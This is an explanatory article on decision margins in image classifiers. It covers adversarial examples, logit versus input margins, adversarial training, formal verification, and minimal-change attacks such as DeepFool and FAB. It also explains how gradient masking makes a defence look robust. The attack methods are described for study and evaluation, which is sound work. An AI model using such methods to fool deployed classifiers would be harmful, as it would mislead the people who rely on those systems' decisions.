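# Decision margins as a cheap test for brittle classifier predictions

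## What a margin is and what counts as an unreliable prediction

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as a photograph to an animal species or a retinal scan to a disease. Most image classifiers are deep neural networks, which learn to do this from labelled examples. Such a network can classify nearly all ordinary photographs correctly and still make decisions that depend on details no person can see.

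The standard illustration is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted its pixel values by about one brightness level, the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. They shifted each value in the direction that increased the error of GoogLeNet, a network trained on the ImageNet photograph collection. According to the radiology overview *Convolutional neural networks*, GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered copy "gibbon" with 99.3%. A human sees no difference between the two pictures. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness* (2016) describes the same kind of failure in a later network, Inception v3, after changes to only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

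Researchers call an input altered in this way an adversarial example, and a procedure that searches for one an attack. Users of a classifier want to know which of its decisions such a small change could reverse. Attacking every incoming image would give them a fair idea, but it takes too much computation for real-time use. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) asked whether they could instead identify these decisions from the gap between the network's two highest output scores, which it produces anyway.

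### From an input to a decision

A network receives a colour image as a list of numbers. Many experiments on this subject use CIFAR-10, a collection of images in ten classes. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels, with a red, green and blue value for each pixel, so the input x is a list of 3,072 numbers.

The network processes x in two stages. A feature extractor h, which contains almost all of the layers, turns the image into a new list of numbers h(x), its features. A final linear layer then computes one raw score, or logit, for each class k from a weight vector wₖ and a constant bₖ:

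fₖ(x) = wₖ · h(x) + bₖ

The predicted class ŷ(x) is the class with the highest logit. To report a confidence, the network passes the logits through the softmax function, which exponentiates each one and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. The results are positive, sum to one, and keep the classes in the same order as the logits.

A classifier divides the space of all possible images into regions, one or more for each class. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes. The two highest logits are tied at these inputs, and *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) defines the boundary by this tie.

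### Three margins

The input margin of x is its distance to the decision boundary, measured in the space of images:

input margin of x = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which ŷ(x + δ) ≠ ŷ(x)

Here δ is a change to the image and ‖δ‖ is its size. Some papers call the input margin the robust radius or the minimum distortion. A classifier is ε-robust at x if no change smaller than ε alters its decision there. Ngnawé and colleagues call an input non-robust if its input margin is at most ε, and a decision on such an input is brittle. Whether a decision is brittle therefore depends on the chosen ε and on how size is measured.

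Researchers commonly measure the size of a change to an image in two ways. The ℓ∞ size is the largest change to any pixel value. With values scaled from 0 to 1, a limit of ε = 8/255 lets every value in the image move by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels at the same time. The ℓ2 size is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes a public leaderboard that uses limits of 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet. Changes within these limits should leave a picture's true label the same.

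These limits allow different changes. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8 levels stays within the ℓ∞ limit but has an ℓ2 size of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit. Changing one value by half its range just meets the ℓ2 limit but is about sixteen times the ℓ∞ limit. An input can therefore be robust under one measure and brittle under the other.

The feature margin is a distance too, but in the space of features, where the geometry is much simpler. Because the logits are linear in h(x), the boundary between the predicted class i and a rival class j is flat, and its distance from h(x) has an exact formula:

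distance to the boundary with j = (fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)) / ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖

The numerator is the gap that has to close, and the denominator is the most that gap can shrink per unit of movement through feature space. For distances other than ℓ2, the denominator uses the matching dual norm. The ratio gives a distance for each rival j, and the feature margin is the smallest of these distances.

The logit margin drops the denominator:

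logit margin of x = fᵢ(x) − the highest fⱼ(x) among the other classes

The logit margin takes one subtraction to compute and equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two highest softmax probabilities. If all the weight vectors are equally far apart, the feature margin's denominator is the same for every pair of classes, and the two margins rank inputs identically. Otherwise the rankings can differ. Suppose three classes have logits 5, 4 and 3, and the top class's weight vector is at distance 1 from the second class's and distance 4 from the third's. The distances to the two boundaries are then 1 and 0.5, so the nearest boundary is the one with the third class, which the logit margin ignores.

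Either of these quantities can differ even more from the input margin, because the feature extractor may greatly amplify some small changes to the image. In the altered copy of the panda image, "gibbon" has 99.3% of the probability, so no other class has more than 0.7%, and the logit margin is at least 4.9. Yet undoing the alteration changes the answer back to "panda", so the input margin is about one brightness level or less, despite the confident output. The logit margin can stand in for the input margin only in networks where the two rank inputs in the same order, a property that Ngnawé and colleagues call margin consistency.

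Definitions of the logit margin also vary between papers. *Does simple trump complex?* and *FragileFlow* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) start from the logit of the true class instead of the predicted one. Their version is negative when the prediction is wrong, which is useful in training, but it requires the correct label, which a new input in deployment doesn't have. The version above, also used in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026), needs no label and is never negative. The two versions agree on correct predictions.

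### Four ways for a prediction to be unreliable

A flag on a prediction might be meant to catch a brittle decision, a wrong prediction, an input unlike the training data, or an input that someone has tampered with. These are different problems, though people often treat them as one. A classifier simple enough to work through by hand can show the differences.

Suppose a machine grades hens' eggs by weight. Eggs of 63 grams or more are large and lighter ones are medium, but the machine has learned to put the boundary at 61 grams. Let ε be 0.1 gram.

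- An egg of 60.95 grams comes out as medium. This is right, and also brittle, since another 0.05 gram would reverse it.
- An egg of 62 grams comes out as large. This is wrong, and stable: the egg would have to lose a full gram before the answer changed.
- An egg of 61.05 grams comes out as large, which is both wrong and brittle.
- An ostrich egg of 1,400 grams comes out as large, with the biggest margin of all, although the machine has never weighed anything like it.
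- A farmer sticks 0.1 gram of wax on the 60.95-gram egg, and it now passes as large. This input is tampered with.

The input margin measures the distance to the machine's own boundary at 61 grams and gives no information about where the true boundary lies. Ngnawé and colleagues likewise note that a non-robust input to a network may lie on either side of the boundary, so a brittleness score cannot show whether the prediction is correct. Errors might still be more common near the boundary, but this has to be measured because it does not follow from the definition of the margin. If errors are more common there, a low margin is a sensible reason for a classifier to abstain, which is called selective classification.

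Stable errors occur in real classifiers too. Kalita and Singh tested a ResNet-18, a common type of image network, on retinal scans and subjected each scan to six mild changes, such as added noise, blur and slightly increased brightness. The network classified only 62.9% of the scans correctly, yet its predictions stayed the same under 91.3% of the changes. One of the six, a two-degree rotation, did not alter these tiny images at all. Even if we exclude it and assume that every prediction that flipped was originally wrong, the wrong predictions would still have stayed the same under about 72% of the remaining changes on average. This shows that a wrong answer can often remain unchanged under ordinary disturbance, but not that the errors were ε-robust, because none of the changes was an attack.

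Tampering is more closely related to brittleness. If a change no larger than ε has reversed a decision, undoing the change reverses it again, so the tampered input, like the waxed egg at 61.05 grams, is itself non-robust at ε. The converse is false, because most inputs near a boundary have not been tampered with. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) uses this relationship to detect adversarial examples. Its argument also requires the network's outputs to change at no more than a fixed rate as the input changes. An adversarial example made within a small budget must then have a small margin in the outputs as well. The guaranteed ceiling on that margin rises with the rate, and it is too high to be useful for a network that can go from "panda" to a 99.3% "gibbon" after a change of one brightness level.

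### Adversarial training and robust accuracy

A test for brittle predictions is useful only if some predictions are not brittle, and in networks trained in the usual way, almost all of them are. Kalita and Singh attacked four such CIFAR-10 networks and reversed 98% of the predictions with changes of up to 4/255, and practically all of them at 8/255. A test that flagged every input would be correct there, but it would not help separate brittle predictions from reliable ones.

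Adversarial training produces networks in which the distinction means something. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

minimise over the weights θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

L is the loss, which grows as the network does worse on an input with true label y. The inner problem is an attack. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used an attack of seven steps. Each step moved the pixel values by 2 brightness levels in whichever direction raised the loss, then brought any value more than 8 levels from the original back within that range. The outer problem is ordinary training on the altered images. Their network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly and 45.8% after a stronger attack of twenty steps. The same architecture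 reached 95.2% on clean images with ordinary training, so training on altered images made the network more resistant to attack but less accurate on clean images.

The 45.8% figure estimates robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a classifier gets right under every change of size at most ε. Croce and colleagues point out that attacks give only an upper bound on this share, because a change that fools the classifier may exist even if an attack fails to find it. Their leaderboard reports accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks, each run on the images for which the earlier ones failed.

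Subtracting robust accuracy from clean accuracy gives the share of inputs on which a classifier is right but brittle. Li and colleagues call such predictions "correct-but-fragile", although they identify them by a small positive logit margin rather than by distance in the input. Such predictions are common. One adversarially trained ResNet-18 in Ngnawé and colleagues' study has 81.85% clean and 36.91% robust accuracy at 8/255, so about 45 of every 100 test images get a correct answer that a small change can overturn. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiles leaderboard results for 98 robust CIFAR-10 models, which average 87.49% clean and 53.44% robust accuracy, a gap of 34 points. The most robust of them has 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy, which is still a gap of 18 points. Because the robust figures are upper bounds, the true gaps are at least this wide.

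### Measuring how well a flag works

Kendall's τ compares two rankings of the same inputs, for instance by logit margin and by input margin. It is the number of pairs of inputs that both rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, all divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed ones give −1. If there are no ties, τ = 2a − 1, where a is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, so τ = 0.74 means that the rankings agree on 87% of pairs. The 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 form about 50 million pairs, so at τ = 0.74 the rankings disagree on about 6.5 million of them.

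Many of those reversals don't make the margin worse at flagging non-robust inputs. If two images are both far inside their decision regions, it hardly matters which ranks higher. AUROC compares only pairs with one robust and one non-robust input. With non-robust inputs as the positive cases, it is the probability that a randomly chosen non-robust input has a smaller logit margin than a randomly chosen robust one. A score with no information gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

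Flagging predictions requires a single threshold. FPR@95 is the share of negative cases flagged by mistake when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the positive cases. Suppose 400 of 1,000 images are non-robust and FPR@95 is 20%. The flag catches 380 of the 400 non-robust images but also 120 of the 600 robust ones, so about a quarter of the flagged images are robust.

AUROC and FPR@95 mean little unless the reader knows which cases count as positive. Kalita and Singh used the highest softmax probability as the score for three different tasks on fourteen CIFAR-10 networks. Its AUROC was 0.920 for telling wrong predictions from correct ones, and 0.890 for telling photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes, from ordinary test images. For telling attacked images (with changes of up to 2/255) from clean ones, its AUROC was 0.370. This is worse than guessing because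 the attack made the networks more confident in their wrong answers than they usually were in their right ones.

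## How distance to the decision boundary explains brittleness

The egg-grading machine uses a single number, so an egg's distance to the boundary is the difference between that number and the cutoff. An image has thousands of numbers, and its distance depends on how the classifier weights them. For a linear classifier, an exact formula gives this distance and already shows how thousands of invisible changes can together reverse a decision.

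### Classifiers with flat boundaries

Take a classifier that computes its logits straight from the pixel values, without a feature extractor:

fₖ(x) = wₖ · x + bₖ

The feature margin's formula then applies to the image itself. A change δ to the image changes the gap between the scores of the predicted class i and another class j by (wᵢ − wⱼ) · δ. The distance to their boundary is therefore the gap divided by the largest reduction in it that a change of size 1 can cause.

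In ℓ2, the most effective change points directly against wᵢ − wⱼ. Per unit of size it takes off the length of that vector, which is its ℓ2 size. In ℓ∞, the most effective change moves every value by the full allowance, up or down according to the sign of its weight difference. This takes off the sum of the absolute entries. The greatest effect per unit of size is the dual norm mentioned earlier, written ‖·‖* here:

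input margin of x = the smallest (fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)) / ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖* among the other classes j

The formula ignores the limits of the pixel range. A black pixel cannot get darker, so the true margin can be somewhat larger.

Suppose a two-class classifier takes a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, every weight difference is +0.02 or −0.02, and the logit gap is 1. The length of the weight difference is 0.02 × √3,072, or about 1.11, so the ℓ2 margin is about 0.90. The sum of the absolute entries is 0.02 × 3,072 = 61.44, so the ℓ∞ margin is about 0.016, or about 4 of 255 brightness levels. The usual CIFAR-10 limits are 0.5 in ℓ2 and 8/255 in ℓ∞, so the decision is robust in ℓ2 but brittle in ℓ∞. Moving one value by four levels changes the gap by only about 0.0003, but moving all 3,072 values by four levels can change it by about 0.96, which nearly closes it.

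Goodfellow and colleagues showed that if a linear model has n weights with an average absolute size of m, changing every input value by ε can shift the score by εmn. This shift grows with n even though no single value moves by more than ε. They showed that even a linear model has adversarial examples, which researchers had previously suspected were caused by the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Their logistic regression, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, misclassified 1.6% of clean images, and 99% when every pixel moved by a quarter of its range in the worst direction.

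The direction of the change matters. If the 3,072 values in the example move by the same four levels but with random signs, most of the effects cancel, and the gap typically shifts by about 1/55 of the amount needed to close it. An image can therefore withstand a lot of random noise and still be brittle. For the same reason, training on random noise gives little protection against attacks. A digit classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues trained on noisy images still misclassified 86% to 90% of attacked images, depending on the kind of noise, while adversarial training reduced the error to 17.9%.

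The formula does not imply that large images are brittle simply because they have many pixels. If each pixel becomes a two-by-two block of copies, each with a quarter of the original weight, the gap and the sum of absolute weights stay the same. The ℓ∞ margin therefore does not change, and the ℓ2 margin doubles. Extra pixels shrink the ℓ∞ margin only if the sum of absolute weights grows faster than the gap.

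In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank the images in three collections to four sizes between 64 and 400 pixels a side and trained 192 networks, each on images of a single size. They then measured the mean squared change per pixel value that was enough to reverse 90% of correct predictions. For the most robust networks, it was about 6 times smaller at 400 pixels than at 64 for photographs of food, and over 20 times smaller for AI-generated images that the network had to sort by generator. But ℓ2 distance depends on the total change, and a 400-pixel image has 39 times as many values as a 64-pixel one, so the distance grew about 2.6-fold for the food photographs and 1.3-fold for the generated images.

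### Deep networks and curvature

In a deep network the gap does not change at a constant rate, but over a small enough region it nearly does. Write gⱼ(x) for the gap fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x). Its gradient ∇gⱼ(x) lists how fast the gap changes with each pixel value, and one backward pass through the network computes it. Putting the gradient in place of the weight difference gives an estimate:

input margin of x ≈ the smallest gⱼ(x) / ‖∇gⱼ(x)‖* among the other classes j

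Goodfellow and colleagues' attack on the panda image used the same approximation, applied to the training loss, to choose the direction of a single step. With ε at a quarter of the pixel range, such a step made a nonlinear digit classifier misclassify 89.4% of test images. This shows that the boundary was often within ε and that the gradient pointed roughly the right way, but not that the formula gives the distance accurately.

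Curvature can make the formula badly wrong. Suppose two images both have a gap of 1, and that in the steepest direction both gaps start to fall at a rate of 1 per unit of distance. The formula then estimates a distance of 1 for both. If the first gap is 1 − t − 2t² at distance t and the second is 1 − t + 0.24t², the first reaches zero at 0.5 and the second at about 1.67. The second image is more than three times as far from the boundary as the first, although both have the same logit margin and the same gradient.

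The estimate can also fail when the gradient is almost zero. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) describes this problem at points far from the boundary, where the network's output has levelled off. One-step attacks are poor at finding the boundary from such points. Dividing by a tiny gradient also gives a very large distance estimate, even if the gap drops steeply a little further on.

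Adversarial training reduces one source of error in the estimate, the curvature of the boundary. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured this curvature close to CIFAR-10 test images in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. The boundary tended to bend away from the image in networks with ordinary training, and was much flatter after adversarial training. Even with a flat boundary, the estimate is not exact, because the gap can fall unevenly between the image and the boundary, as it does in the two-image example.

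### A distance that the margin guarantees

A guarantee needs a limit on how fast the gap can fall anywhere near the image, which the slope at the image itself does not give. Suppose that within distance r of x, no gap between the predicted class and another class changes by more than L times the distance from x. A change of size d then leaves every gap at or above the logit margin minus L × d. As long as that is positive, the decision stands:

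input margin of x ≥ the smaller of r and (logit margin of x) / L

L is a local Lipschitz constant, a cap on how fast a function can change within a region. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) introduced guaranteed lower bounds of this kind for individual inputs. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) gives a version with a separate constant for each rival class. The form above, for ℓ2 distance and correct predictions, comes from *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (Khazem, 2026). Khazem adds that if the cap applies to each logit separately, the denominator must be 2L, because one logit can fall while the other rises.

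The guaranteed distance depends on the radius over which L is calculated. In the earlier example, the gap along one direction is 1 − t − 2t². Within 0.5 of the image, the gap falls by at most 2 per unit of distance from the image, so L is 2 and the guarantee is 0.5, the exact distance to the boundary in that direction. Within a radius of 1, L is 3 and the guarantee drops to 0.33. For a real network, L has to cover every direction in thousands of dimensions. Finding it is much harder than computing a gradient, and overestimating it to be safe makes the guaranteed distance too small to be useful.

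A large logit margin guarantees no minimum distance to the boundary unless L is also known. Multiplying all of a network's logits by ten makes L and every logit margin ten times larger but leaves every boundary where it was. Within a single network the scale is the same for all images, but L can still vary between them. A logit margin of 5 with L = 10 guarantees a distance of at least 0.5, while a margin of 1 with L = 1 guarantees at least 1, provided that r is large enough. The altered panda is an extreme case, because its large logit margin shrinks to zero about twenty times as steeply as the gap in the linear example does in the worst direction. Even when L is known, the guaranteed minimums don't determine which of two images is closer to the boundary, since the true distances can exceed them by different amounts.

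Khazem also tried to raise the ratio through training, by penalising small logit margins and predictions that change under noise or blur. On CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes, the average margin rose from 2.31 to 3.64 and the measured sensitivity fell from 4.87 to 3.52, so the ratio went from 0.47 to 1.03. These ratios are not guaranteed distances, because Khazem estimated sensitivity from ten samples of random noise per image, and random noise rarely points in the steepest direction. In the linear example, the average sensitivity over random directions would be about 0.016 instead of the true 1.11. Dividing the margin by that average would put the boundary 63 units away, when the real distance is 0.90.

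### Whether a small margin explains anything

For a single image and a single ε, saying that a decision is brittle because its input margin is small only repeats the definition of brittleness.

A decision can be brittle because its logit margin is small, because that margin falls steeply as the input changes, or both. Separating these two causes yields testable predictions. Random noise should do far less harm than an attack of the same size, as Goodfellow and colleagues found. Rescaling the logits should not change brittleness, so training that only makes them larger should not help. If the margin falls at a similar rate around different images, the images with the smallest logit margins should be nearest the boundary. The logit-margin test relies on this last prediction, which holds in some networks but not in others.

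The division does not explain why trained networks respond so steeply to changes that people cannot see. Researchers have proposed several explanations, based on the data, the training or the geometry of images.

### Why boundaries lie so close to images

Some theorems show that if each class spreads smoothly enough over a high-dimensional space, most of its members must lie near the boundary of any classifier. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues checked whether real images meet this condition by measuring the volume of a box around all the images in a class. The volume shrank at least exponentially as the number of pixel values grew, so the images occupy a tiny part of the space. When the researchers put their measurements into one of the theorems, the guaranteed minimum probability of an adversarial example came out below zero, so the result doesn't show whether such examples are likely.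 They leave open whether geometry or network design makes larger images easier to attack.

Paiton and colleagues' measurements contradict another early idea, that adversarial examples sit in rare, isolated pockets that ordinary test images happen to miss. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, they searched for the nearest boundary point, then for the nearest one in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on. The distance grew slowly and smoothly. In a network with ordinary training, the change needed to reach the boundary was still hard to see in the fiftieth direction, and the boundary usually stayed close between these directions as well. Fifty is a small share of the 3,072 dimensions of the input space, but far more than an isolated pocket would span.

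In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) argue that the regions networks assign to classes are too big. They started from images of random noise and adjusted each one until a network assigned it to a chosen class with over 90% confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions. Real photographs of a class vary in about 10 by the same measure. A region that extends in nearly every direction passes close to almost any image. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had regions with fewer dimensions, down to about 250.

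However, part of that correlation may come from the method. Each search starts from fresh noise and stops as soon as the network is confident. If the boundary is close, the image barely moves, and the collection keeps nearly all the dimensions of the noise it started from. Small distances could therefore cause the high dimension as much as result from it.

### Useful but fragile features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) traces small margins to the data. A feature here is any measurement of an image that correlates with its label. It is non-robust if a small change to the image can destroy or reverse that correlation.

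A small calculation shows why an accurate classifier would use such features. Suppose each input consists of two independent numbers. The first averages +1 in the positive class and −1 in the negative class, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. The second averages +0.05 and −0.05, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.05. A classifier can reach 84% accuracy using either number alone. The best classifier adds the first number to 20 times the second and reaches 92%. But its boundary is only 0.10 from the average member of the positive class, at (1, 0.05), compared with 1.0 for a classifier that uses only the first number. Ordinary training rewards accuracy, so it favours the classifier with the nearer boundary.

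Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real image collections contain such features. They altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that an ordinary network mistook it for another class, then relabelled it as that class. To a person, all the new labels looked wrong. The researchers then trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. It reached 63.3% accuracy when the new classes were chosen at random, compared with 10% for guessing. In a harder version, every class had a fixed substitute, so the visible content of the images consistently matched the wrong label. The new network still reached 43.7%, so the small alterations must have carried real information about the classes. Ilyas and colleagues add that adversarial examples may also have other causes.

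If networks build boundaries out of informative features, the boundary should be near in informative directions and far in others. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, first tested this on artificial data with 100 dimensions. One dimension separated the two classes, and the other 99 were noise. The median distance to the trained network's boundary was 2.50 along the informative direction. It was 12.36 when the search could use only the 99 noise dimensions, and 102 when it could use only three directions chosen at random from those.

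With real images, nobody knows the informative directions in advance, so Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues sorted image changes by spatial frequency, from broad shifts in shade to fine grain. For ImageNet photographs, the boundary was close for coarse changes and distant for fine ones. They then swapped the coarse and fine content in every image and trained a network on the altered images. The small margins moved to the fine changes, so the data, and not just the network's design, determined where the margins were small.

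In CIFAR-10, margins were small across the whole range from coarse to fine changes. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed the fine content from the training images, the margin for fine changes became far larger, while accuracy on the original test images fell by only about three points. Because this experiment changed a cause of small margins and measured the effect, it is stronger evidence against the charge of circularity than a correlation would be. Adversarial training also increased margins, most of all for fine changes.

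Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, found that many fragile features are entangled with robust ones, so the two kinds can't always be cleanly separated. A pattern that looks meaningless on its own can be tied to something a person would recognise.

### Attacks that use no feature

Fragile features do not explain every small margin. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) separated attacks that exploit features from attacks that exploit a quirk of one trained network. Networks of the same design that start from different random weights tend to learn similar features, so an attack on one network that changes a feature should also affect the others.

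For each successful attack, Crawford and colleagues compared the average output of four such sister networks before and after the alteration. They divided the change by the typical difference in output between clean images of the two classes to get a score. A score near 1 means the sister networks respond as if the image had changed class. A score near 0 means they hardly respond, and Crawford and colleagues call such an attack an adversarial bug. In a separate check, they built attacks designed not to change the sister networks' output. Small random crops, rotations and colour shifts restored the original label in about 86% of these attacks, but in under 5% of ordinary ones.

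The share of successful CIFAR-10 attacks with a score below 0.10 depended strongly on the size of the change and on how the network had learned:

| Largest change per pixel value | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
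| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

Bugs dominate the smallest attacks on the ordinary network and almost disappear from the larger ones. They may still be there at 8/255, but the attack pushes towards a chosen class as hard as its budget allows, and with a larger budget it gets further by changing features. The input margin depends on the smallest sufficient change, so the top rows are the relevant ones. Many of the smallest margins in an ordinary network seem to come from weak spots that its sister networks do not share. Retraining the network would probably remove those spots, but it could create new ones just as close to the same images.

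The cause of these spots is less clear. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes one mechanism. A network can store more features than it has independent directions if the features overlap, and an attacker can add up many small overlaps until they activate a feature that is not in the image. Crawford and colleagues found another clue in the curvature of the loss, which has a sharp minimum around a bug but curves about as gently around an attack that uses features as it does around a clean image.

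Sharpness-aware training, which seeks weights where the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly, removed many of the bugs. It raised accuracy under attacks of size 1/255 from 66.5% to 79.1%, but accuracy at 5/255 was 0.7% with or without it. The average ℓ2 change needed to alter features was also the same with or without it, at 0.38. Reducing sharpness therefore widened some of the smallest margins but left the fragile features as they were. Adversarial training protected against small bugs and also made the features harder to change, with an average ℓ2 change of 1.61 needed to alter them.

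## What it costs to estimate the distance to the boundary

The distances in these experiments came from attacks, which give only upper bounds on the input margin, because an attack can miss a smaller change that would also work. If the upper bound is ε or less, the decision is brittle. Other methods prove a lower bound, and the decision is robust if that bound is above ε. Still others return an estimate, which can't prove that a decision is brittle or robust because it can be too high or too low.

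Most of the compute goes into passes through the network. A forward pass turns an image into logits, and a backward pass computes a gradient. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) counts a backward pass as two forward passes.

### Exact verification

Many image networks are built from ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If every ReLU stayed either on or off, the network would be linear and the distance would be easy to compute. But changing the image can switch units, and n units have 2ⁿ possible combinations of states. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes how splitting the problem into these cases becomes a bottleneck as n grows. *Reluplex* (2017) proves that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The Reluplex algorithm solves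 the linear part first and delays splitting into cases. Researchers used it to verify properties of networks designed to run on board aircraft, each with 300 ReLUs.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, handled much larger networks. They wrote each ReLU as a set of linear constraints with one on/off variable a. If the unit's input x must lie between l and u, its output y satisfies:

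y ≥ x, y ≥ 0, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ x − l(1 − a), where a is 0 or 1

Setting a = 1 forces y = x, and a = 0 forces y = 0. If l is at least zero or u is at most zero, the unit cannot switch and needs no variable. The difficulty therefore depends less on the total number of units than on how many can switch when the image changes by up to ε. On one classifier of handwritten digits, Tjeng and colleagues needed an average of 3.5 seconds per image when they computed l and u only for images within ε of the original, and 58 seconds when they used ranges valid for every possible image.

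The solver checks whether an adversarial example exists within a given ε, and a binary search over ε then gives the distance to the boundary. Tjeng and colleagues verified properties of networks with over 100,000 ReLUs. For one digit classifier, they found that 4.38% of test images had an adversarial example within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1 and showed that the rest had none. Their time limit was usually 20 minutes per image.

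Faster verifiers calculate a loose range for each layer's outputs. The image is robust if these ranges rule out a changed decision, but otherwise the result is inconclusive. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 verification competition, starts with such ranges and, where they are too loose, splits the problem into cases. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) still call neural network verification "an open problem" in their competition report, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Their rules allow up to six hours for a set of related questions, or 3.6 minutes each for a set of 100. They also point out that very close to the boundary, rounding can cause different implementations of the same network to give the same image different classes.

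### Attacks that look for the smallest change

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) bases an attack on the distance formula for flat boundaries. It treats the network as linear around the current image and uses the gaps and their gradients to estimate the distance to each rival class. It then moves the image onto the nearest estimated boundary and repeats the calculation from there until the class changes. Because these steps can approach the boundary without crossing it, DeepFool enlarges the total change by 2% at the end.

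DeepFool succeeds on one of the two gaps used earlier to illustrate curvature and fails on the other. Along the gap 1 − t + 0.24t², its steps land at 1, 1.46, 1.63 and 1.665. The last is just short of the boundary at 1.667, and the enlargement moves the image across. Along the gap 1 − t − 2t², the first step lands at 1, well past the boundary at 0.5. The class has changed, so DeepFool stops and reports about twice the true distance.

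Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that their method, DeepFool, might not find the smallest change that fools a classifier, but it found much smaller changes than a single step along the gradient's sign. On GoogLeNet, DeepFool's average change was 0.19% of the image's ℓ2 norm, compared with 4.7% for the one-step attack. Part of this difference arises because they gave the one-step attack a single ε for all images, large enough to fool 90% of them, and measured the result in ℓ2 although the attack is designed for ℓ∞.

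Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, designed an attack, FAB, that keeps searching after it has crossed the boundary. With their settings for CIFAR-10, it works as follows:

1. Estimate the nearest flat boundary from the current image, as DeepFool does.
2. Find the point on that boundary closest to the current image and the point closest to the original image, keeping all pixel values within their valid range.
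3. Move to a weighted average of these two points, overshooting by 5% to help cross the real boundary. The point closest to the original gets a weight of at most 10%, which keeps the search from drifting away.
4. If the class has changed, record the size of the change if it is the smallest so far. Then go back 10% of the way to the original image and continue.
5. After the last round, search along the line between the best altered image and the original, using three forward passes.

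FAB can then restart from a random point near the original image. Along the gap where DeepFool went wrong, FAB's first three crossings are at 1.05, 0.57 and 0.50.

Each round of FAB takes two forward passes and one backward pass, and each restart adds the three passes of the final search. In Croce and Hein's tests, FAB took about 1.2 seconds per CIFAR-10 image with 10 restarts and 12 seconds with 100. The backward pass also takes more computation as the number of classes grows, because FAB needs a gradient for every logit. For datasets like ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, Croce and Hein recommend a version that targets one chosen rival class at a time.

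### Why a weak attack overstates the margin

An attack that finds only large changes gives a high upper bound on the distance to the boundary, and one that finds nothing gives no bound. Treating either result as the actual distance makes the classifier look more robust than it is.

Croce and Hein found an extreme case in a CIFAR-10 network that other researchers had proposed as a defence. The network appeared to have a robust accuracy of 90.2% at 8/255 under projected gradient descent (PGD), the kind of iterative attack that Mądry and colleagues used in adversarial training. Croce and Hein then divided all its logits by a million, which changes none of its decisions, and the same attack cut the figure to 12.9%. PGD with larger steps reduced it to 2.5%, and FAB reduced it to 0.3%.

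The original logits were so large that the softmax probability of the predicted class was practically 1. The gradient of the training loss then rounded to zero and gave PGD no direction to follow, a problem called gradient masking. FAB avoids this problem because it divides each gap by the gap's own gradient, and multiplying the logits by a constant scales both equally.

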